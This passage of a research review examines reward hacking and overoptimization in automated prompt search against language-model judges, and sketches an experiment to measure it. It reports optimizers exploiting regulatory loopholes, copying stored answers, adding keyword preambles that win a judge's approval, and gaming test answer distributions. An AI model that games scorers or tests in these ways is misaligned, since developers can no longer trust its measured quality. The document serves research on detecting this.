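Some behaviour may be learnable through weight changes but hard to describe in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll found some support for this, since most of their prompts never matched reinforcement learning. But the gap narrowed when they gave GEPA examples from the trained model, so part of the gap came from failing to find the strategy rather than from being unable to express it. In a related result from Liu and colleagues, a model trained only on real regulations beat models trained directly on the planted and fictional environments by more than 15 points, so the weights could support better strategies than direct training had found.

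**Search effort.** All the methods had the same number of attempts, but reinforcement learning also spent computation on updating the weights. EvoPrompt's first strategy covered 43.4% of the known loopholes in real regulations on average, and reinforcement learning's first covered 44.4%. After five strategies, the figures were 50.3% and 57.2%. More attempts alone might not help every text method, because IterPrompt found no further known loopholes after its first ten strategies. None of these baselines asked a model to diagnose failures and rewrite a reusable prompt, as GEPA does, so text search may be able to find more than these results show.

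**Reluctance.** A proposer might avoid writing exploits because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the model often refused when asked outright to find and use a loophole, but almost never when the same task was presented as an ordinary request to maximize a score. Refusals therefore cannot explain why reinforcement learning found more exploits than best-of-n. A model could still hold back by proposing only mild strategies, which would not show up as refusals. In the sycophancy study, at least, the proposer openly wrote the harmful strategy into the prompt.

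The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, but the search procedure clearly matters. *PrefPO* reports that TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism, gamed the evaluation criteria at a rate of 86%, compared with 37% for its own method, which uses pairwise preferences.

### A budget measures effort, not reach

The number of attempts needed to find an exploit depends on how easily the proposer can work out what the scorer rewards. The essays in Pan and colleagues' study went through only five rewrites. Wahi's production runs also lasted about five iterations each, although the report does not give the iteration in which the keyword preamble appeared. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a proposer that learns from critiques finds a rare exploit far sooner than one that guesses blindly.

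Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to 100 iterations in five environments. The highest score came in the first iteration for airline tickets, before training had taken effect, in the second for credit cards, and in the 51st for government procurement. The early peaks are partly explained by new rules that kept closing the loopholes already found. The number of distinct loopholes still kept growing, reaching 65 for airline tickets and 46 for procurement by the 100th iteration. A low cap on iterations would have reduced the variety of exploits, but in two of the five environments it would not have prevented the highest-scoring one.

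A search can also use a large budget without improving the score. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make an 8-billion-parameter model endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. The score rewarded less sycophancy. After about 8,000 metric calls, GEPA had found no improvement and returned the original instruction.

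Even the number of attempts in that run is unclear. The selection set had 1,000 prompts, so about 7,000 calls remained after GEPA scored the original instruction. With minibatches of three, GEPA could have tested about seven proposals with those calls if each one reached full validation, or more than 1,100 if none did.

KL penalties, which limit how much a model's behaviour changes, also did little to stop exploitation. Liu and colleagues tested five penalty strengths in three of their environments. Reinforcement learning found 67% to 73% of the known loopholes with the penalties and 70% without them. The runs lasted only ten iterations, so the models may not have changed enough for the penalties to matter.

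Restricting what an agent can access can be more effective than limiting how much it searches. An agent that cannot open the stored answers cannot copy them, however many attempts it gets. Restricting access is harder to use against a judge's keyword preferences, because the agent can infer them from the judge's ordinary verdicts.

### Reading the prompt

A developer can read a prompt and try to remove an exploit by editing it. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to delete the passages that described exploitation. This generally reduced the exploitation and improved the model's true performance, because the prompts also contained useful advice. A developer only needs to inspect the final prompt, no matter how many candidates the search scored.

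This safeguard has limits. Biddulph and Carroll designed the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for. In a few cases, leftover phrases that seemed harmless still triggered the exploit after the main description was gone. A prompt also doesn't have to mention a shortcut that the model takes without instructions. In an early version of the word-chain task, for example, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization began.

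The wording can also vary from run to run. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for prompts that would capture the sycophancy in a set of preference data. For one small model, three runs with different random seeds produced prompts with auditing scores of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.9. The best prompt contained the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say", and the worst was an instruction to be mean. A search's history can be harder to interpret than its result. Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that optimizers such as GEPA do not label the reasons for their changes. In one of their tests, GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50%.

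Wahi's system used a language model to review each proposed edit before applying it. Over about 50 iterations, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. When the reviewer rejected an edit, the optimizer could try again up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. An edit that passed on the third attempt might therefore satisfy the reviewer without improving on the earlier attempts.

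A reader sometimes cannot tell from a rule's wording alone whether it is legitimate. Suppose a prompt tells the contract reviewer to reject any term longer than 24 months. That limit will also be correct for new contracts if it comes from company policy, but it may not be if the optimizer inferred it from three failed cases that happened to have longer terms. Wahi therefore recommends asking where a rule came from.

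### Better judges and judge panels

Another response is to improve the scorer. Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring the code-quality judge closer to the reference scores. Four rounds of changes to the rubric brought no improvement. In the sixth round, the judge had to explain its reasoning before giving a score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. But the original judge had already agreed with the reference on 25 of the 54 codebases, and the new version agreed on only three more. Part of that gain may be luck, since this version was the best of six.

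Developers can also combine several judges, so that a prompt has to satisfy more than one. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, and nine judges were worth only 2.18.

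As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across families and prompt styles.

These figures come from ordinary test items, which differ from the answers a search produces. In the second study, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case in the whole set. If a search finds a kind of answer that every judge overrates, it can make that kind of answer common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges under such pressure by training models through self-play. It found that errors transferred between model families and that combining the judges' scores did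 not withstand the optimization. The same weakness would matter in a prompt search, although the paper did not test one.

A panel still offers some protection against a single judge's quirks. Wahi suggests favouring candidates that all the judges support over those that one judge rates exceptionally highly. The contract judge's keyword preference would then have less influence, unless the other judges shared it.

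### Evaluation outside the search

Researchers can also keep a second judge out of the search and use it only to score the final prompt. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimized prompts for legal questions against one judge and then scored them with another. Prompts optimized for a lenient judge transferred to strict judges better than the reverse, and sometimes scored higher than prompts optimized directly for the strict judge. If a gain disappears under the second judge, it probably depended on the first judge's preferences. If the gain remains, the answers may be better, or the two judges may share a preference.

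Expert ratings or hidden tests provide stronger evidence, and a small number can reveal a large gap. In the earlier example, the judge passed 76% of explanations on new clauses, while experts accepted 45%. If experts rated 30 of those explanations, the standard error of their acceptance rate would be about 9 percentage points, so the 31-point gap would be easy to detect. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 400 ratings.

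Expert ratings, like held-out tasks, are no longer independent if developers use them to choose among prompts, because the search can then begin to favour prompts with flaws those experts overlook.

Wahi adds test cases that no legitimate answer can pass, modelled on the faulty case that exposed the stored answers. Passing one of these cases triggers an investigation and does not count towards quality. The cases can detect leaked answers even when no one knows how the leak occurred, but they would not have caught the keyword prompt, which had no access to the expected answers.

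## What happens to true quality as the search budget grows

Gao and colleagues fitted curves of true quality for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues also did so for best-of-n, and Rafailov and colleagues for direct alignment. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a curve for text-space search, whether the budget is measured in candidates, rounds or rollout groups. Existing studies mostly compare a few budgets, or only the start and end of a search.

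These comparisons can show three different patterns. Suppose that after 10 candidate prompts the contract judge passes 60% of explanations and experts accept 50%. After 100 candidates, the result might be:

- a plateau, with both figures unchanged;
- a widening gap, with the judge passing 75% and experts still accepting 50%;
- a real decline, with the judge passing 75% and experts accepting 42%.

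Only the real decline is overoptimization in the strict sense.

### A research agent tested on 500 new tasks

Lumer and colleagues give the most detailed account of a single search. Their agent has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes a report and one for a researcher that looks for sources. A wrong answer scores zero. Otherwise the score, between 0 and 1, depends on whether the cited links exist, whether the sources are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Language models judge relevance and support.

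The search had 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one of the training, selection and test sets. The 500 test tasks covered 254 topics. GEPA produced these candidates within its 240 metric calls:

| Candidate | Rewritten from | Words in the two prompts | Score on 24 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting prompts | 1,069 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,754 | 0.725 |
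| 2 | 1 | 2,535 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,068 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 2 | 3,611 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,039 | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,336 | 0.840 |

Candidate 4 won selection with a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds also produced real gains, but the selection scores overstated those gains by very different amounts.

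| Run | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on test tasks | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The run with the smallest gain on the selection tasks had the second-largest gain on the test tasks.

Luck could explain most of the overstatement in the first run. Scores under the starting prompts had a standard deviation of 0.292 across test tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. The highest score among seven equally good candidates would be inflated by about 1.35 standard errors on average, or 0.08. The actual inflation was 0.093 (0.874 − 0.781). The other 0.030 of the overstatement came from the starting prompts scoring lower on the selection tasks than on the test tasks.

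The match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation wrongly assumes that the seven errors are independent. All the candidates were scored on the same 24 tasks, and many shared large parts of their text. The test results imply that a little under 40% of the variation in scores was common to the starting and winning prompts. Common variation does not affect which candidate wins, and removing it lowers the prediction to about 0.06. The candidates also differed in real quality, which would lower the prediction further, but GEPA used the selection scores to choose which candidates to revise, which could raise it. The calculation therefore shows only that the effect of luck is large enough to matter.

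### The answer key and the longest prompts

Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers and source addresses. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) notes that GEPA version 0.0.7 instructs the reflection model to copy domain-specific facts from the feedback into the prompt, which may explain how the questions and answers got there.

The answer key in the prompts can't have inflated the score by supplying answers to the selection questions, because those covered other topics. It also didn't help with the questions it contained. On the 24 training questions, the winning prompts scored 0.090 higher than the starting prompts, about the same gain as on new topics, and the agent's score for correct answers stayed at 0.92. Training topics with answers in the prompts gained 0.089, and the other training topics gained 0.090.

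Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions on the training topics. Scores rose by 0.071 on topics in the answer key and by 0.154 on the others. The researchers suggest that the key slightly harmed performance, but with 48 questions in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The useful part of the prompts was a set of general rules, such as putting the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim. With the answer key removed, the prompts gained 0.047 over the starting prompts on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full version. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

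Candidates 5 and 6, the last and longest, scored 0.069 and 0.034 below their parent on the selection tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to excessive length, but they never ran these candidates on the test tasks, and the difference between two prompts' scores on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The parent was also the highest scorer, so luck had probably raised its score, and equally good rewrites would tend to score lower. Nor do these drops show overoptimization, which would require the proxy score to rise.

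### Changing the judge's feedback

In the feedback comparison mentioned earlier, Lumer and colleagues ran each of the four versions twice with the same budget, then scored all the resulting prompts on 120 new tasks with the same judge setup.

| Feedback during the search | Average gain on selection tasks | Average gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: fine-grained score and comments on each aspect | 0.118 | 0.075 |
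| Coarse scores with three levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Standard feedback, with each answer scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One combined number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

The combined number gave the only negative average on new tasks. If the run that accepted no rewrite counts as zero, the other run lost about 0.042. That is roughly one and a half standard errors on 120 tasks, which is weak evidence of harm. In that run, the proxy score rose on the selection tasks and fell on new ones, but luck in the selection score could produce the same pattern.

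Scoring each answer three times did not bring the selection gain closer to the gain on new tasks. Repeated scoring cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of 24 tasks. With only two runs per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

All of these gains on new tasks are still gains in proxy scores, because language models did the judging. To check the judges, one of the researchers assessed 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing their verdicts. The judge of factual support agreed with the human on 80% of the pairs compared, and it was too lenient in seven of the nine disagreements. On 12 test tasks, a judge from another developer measured a gain of 0.129, while the original judges measured 0.069. This suggests that the improvement does not depend on one developer's judges. But the comparison covers only 12 tasks and only the starting and winning prompts,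 so it is weak evidence of how true quality changed during the search.

### More candidates in each round

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how test accuracy changes with the number of candidates, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They optimized prompts for logic puzzles about who is lying. In each round, a language model wrote one to five new prompts, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current prompt on a validation set. They ran each setting 15 times.

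Test accuracy tended to rise with the number of prompts per round, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.246, p = 0.0025). Five prompts per round did significantly better than accepting every rewrite unchecked, but a single checked prompt did not. The benefit therefore seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from blocking bad ones.

Melcer and colleagues used ten rounds in their main experiments, so these settings amount to 10 to 50 candidates. Best-of-n can keep improving over a much wider range, so it is not surprising that there was no decline here. The search also chose prompts by comparing answers with a fixed key, so there was no lenient judge to exploit.

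One of the most successful prompts for the puzzles did exploit the test itself, by telling the model never to accept "unknown" as an answer. That answer is correct for some puzzles, but the model gave it far too often, so the false instruction raised accuracy. The instruction came from another language model's mistaken criticism of an earlier answer. Melcer and colleagues call this exploit prevalence hacking, because it improves accuracy on the common answers at the expense of a rare one. The instruction would also raise accuracy on new puzzles from the same source, and only a test with more "unknown" answers would expose the problem.

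Zhou and Cheng's two-stage search could be used to plot true quality over a wider range of search budgets, but they kept the pool at 100 prompts and the number of full validations at 20, so their results do not show the effect of changing either.

Comparing search methods does not fill this gap. Chang and Chen (*Naive Prompt Optimization*, 2026) repeatedly revised one prompt instead of keeping a pool of alternatives. Their method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with a stronger proposer. A curve measured with one proposer may therefore not apply to another, even when both searches score the same number of candidates.

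There is even less evidence for rollout groups. The mathematics experiment described earlier compared only groups of five with single attempts, and a peak cannot be identified from two group sizes.

### More rounds of rewriting

Melcer and colleagues also ran their search for 100 rounds, or ten passes over 30 training questions, with five runs on each of three benchmarks. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, and they saw no sign of overfitting. When they supplied wrong answers to the training questions, the search did not learn those either. They suggest that current models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt, while earlier studies with weaker models found improvements over many rounds.

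Other studies find that most of the change comes early. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimizer rewrote an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections in the first round, but only 1.3 in the second and third. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) optimized prompts for identifying the position a text takes on an issue. Over ten iterations, most scores rose early, then improved more slowly and fluctuated more, with some sharp drops and recoveries. These were validation scores, so they do not show whether true quality changed in the same way.

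Many plots of prompt search show the best selection score found so far, which can only rise or stay level, so they could not reveal a decline in true quality. Lumer and colleagues plot their main search this way, as do Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) for AdaGEPA, a version of GEPA that chooses some of its training examples to target the current prompt's weaknesses. To show a decline, researchers would have to save the leading prompt at several points in the search and test each version independently.

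In a dialogue task, Chen and colleagues tested prompts from two search budgets on new dialogues. The prompts AdaGEPA had found after 560 rollouts, half the full budget, did better than those standard GEPA had found with the full budget. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than doubling the budget, but this result does not show that standard GEPA's prompts got worse in the second half of the search.

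Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores on four tasks after only 102, 32, 6 and 179 training rollouts, not counting those used for validation. These figures measure how quickly scores rose, but not what would happen if the search continued far beyond that point.

There is better evidence for a widening gap. In Hu and Tang's rewriting loops, the selection score became more inflated over the first rounds. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent added mathematical advice to a prompt, which raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%. After 16 candidates, the agent submitted a prompt that it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is about four answers, too small to show that the agent's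 judgement was a better guide than the validation score.

### Searches that reduced accuracy

*BayesPO* (2026) reports some of the clearest declines in true quality. It compares prompts from APE with prompts from a longer search that used only six examples. The search minimized a training objective, so lower values are better.

| Task | Training objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second Letter | 178 → 91 | 10% → 63% |
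| Word in Context | 236 → 129 | 8% → 34% |
| Membership | 324 → 147 | 81% → 49% |
| Starting With | 191 → 141 | 33% → 14% |

The objective improved in all four cases, but accuracy fell sharply in two. For Membership, the new prompt included a very specific length limit that probably suited the six examples but not the wider task. This is overfitting to a tiny sample rather than exploitation of a judge. With only two prompts per task, the results cannot show whether accuracy rose before it fell.

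In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, GEPA's prompts scored below the unoptimized system in five of ten comparisons, and MIPROv2's in three. MIPROv2's largest loss was on instruction following, where accuracy fell from 39.28% to 31.33%. The training and selection tasks for that benchmark came from different data than the test tasks, so the prompts may have been tuned in ways that suited only the training and selection tasks. Some of the other losses were below one percentage point.

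In two other studies, gains on the original tasks transferred poorly. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) optimized agents on one set of tasks and then introduced another. GEPA made strong gains on the first set, but these either helped little on the second or hurt performance there. In *p1* (2026), optimizing on a single training prompt raised the training reward but did not generalize.

All of these declines could result from too few tasks or from a change in the kind of task. The essay experiment in the previous section is closer to the best-of-n result, but it did not select among candidates and stopped after five rewrites. Wahi's keyword prompt is an example of a widening gap. In the same report, mislabelled contracts produced a worse prompt, but there were no measurements at different budgets. We therefore know that text searches can reduce true quality, but not how the risk changes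 with the budget.

### An experiment to measure the curve

Zhang and colleagues define the quantity that such an experiment should measure. For each budget B, it is the expected performance, on new tasks, of the text the search returns. The average covers repeated searches, so one lucky run does not determine the result.

In the experiment, the search would use only a proxy judge, and a gold judge would score the chosen prompts afterwards. Researchers could train proxy judges of several sizes on the gold judge's labels, as Gao and colleagues did, to see whether better judges withstand more search. Where hidden tests exist, they would be a stronger gold standard. Otherwise, experts should rate some of the answers, including some from the highest-scoring prompts, in case those prompts also exploit the gold judge.

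**Candidates without feedback.** A proposer would first write 1,024 prompts without seeing any scores. The proxy judge would score each prompt on 256 selection tasks, and the gold judge would score each on fresh tasks. The researchers could then estimate the result for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 candidates without running a separate search for each number. If r is a prompt's rank by proxy score, with 1 the lowest, its chance of winning among n prompts drawn at random from the pool is

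C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(1,024, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives one point on the curve. At n = 1,024 a single prompt has all the weight, so the experiment would need several separate pools to measure the upper end reliably.

The researchers would then run searches in which the proposer learns from earlier results. A search could reach 1,024 candidates in 256 rounds of four rewrites or in 16 rounds of 64. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the number of rounds from that of the number of candidates. Each version should run with the same proposer and three levels of feedback: only the identity of the winning prompt, the scores of all the prompts, or those scores plus written critiques. For methods that learn from rollout groups, the researchers could divide the same number of attempts into many small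 groups or a few large ones.

A search with feedback has to run in full, because each new prompt depends on earlier scores. But researchers can save the highest-scoring prompt so far at increasing intervals during the run, then score all the saved prompts with the gold judge at the end. The gold scores must not influence the search.

Both judges should score every saved prompt on the same new tasks, to separate luck from the scorer's errors. The test must be large enough to detect a modest decline. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each solved 16 of 24 development tasks but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out tasks. With the variation that Lumer and colleagues observed, the measured difference between two prompts on 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.014. Their three runs gave gains between 0.079 and 0.130, so each setting would also need perhaps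 ten runs.

To measure how much each saved prompt changes the model's behaviour, the researchers should also estimate the KL divergence between the model's answers under that prompt and under the original one, for whole answers rather than per token. Running ordinary best-of-n with the same model, judges and tasks would allow a direct comparison.

Cost may be one reason nobody has published this experiment. Scoring 1,024 prompts on 256 tasks takes 262,144 rollouts, more than 1,000 times as many as one of the GEPA runs by Lumer and colleagues took. Melcer and colleagues estimate that their experiments, with far fewer candidates per search, used 5.7 billion tokens and cost about $42,500. Using a small open model and tasks with short answers would make the larger experiment cheaper.

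The main comparison would plot the gold score separately against the number of candidates, the proxy score on new tasks, and the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the gold score peaks after 30 candidates in searches with detailed critiques and after 500 in searches without feedback, but at the same proxy score in both. A fixed limit on candidates would then be a poor safeguard, and the proxy score would give a better warning. If the peaks instead occurred at the same KL divergence, researchers could use the same measure of distance for text search and best-of-n.

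Researchers could test a fitted formula by using results for up to 256 candidates to predict the gold score at 1,024, much as Gao and colleagues checked their formula at larger n. A score that was still rising at 1,024 could still decline later. In the earlier numerical example for best-of-n, the score peaked at about 1,400 draws.
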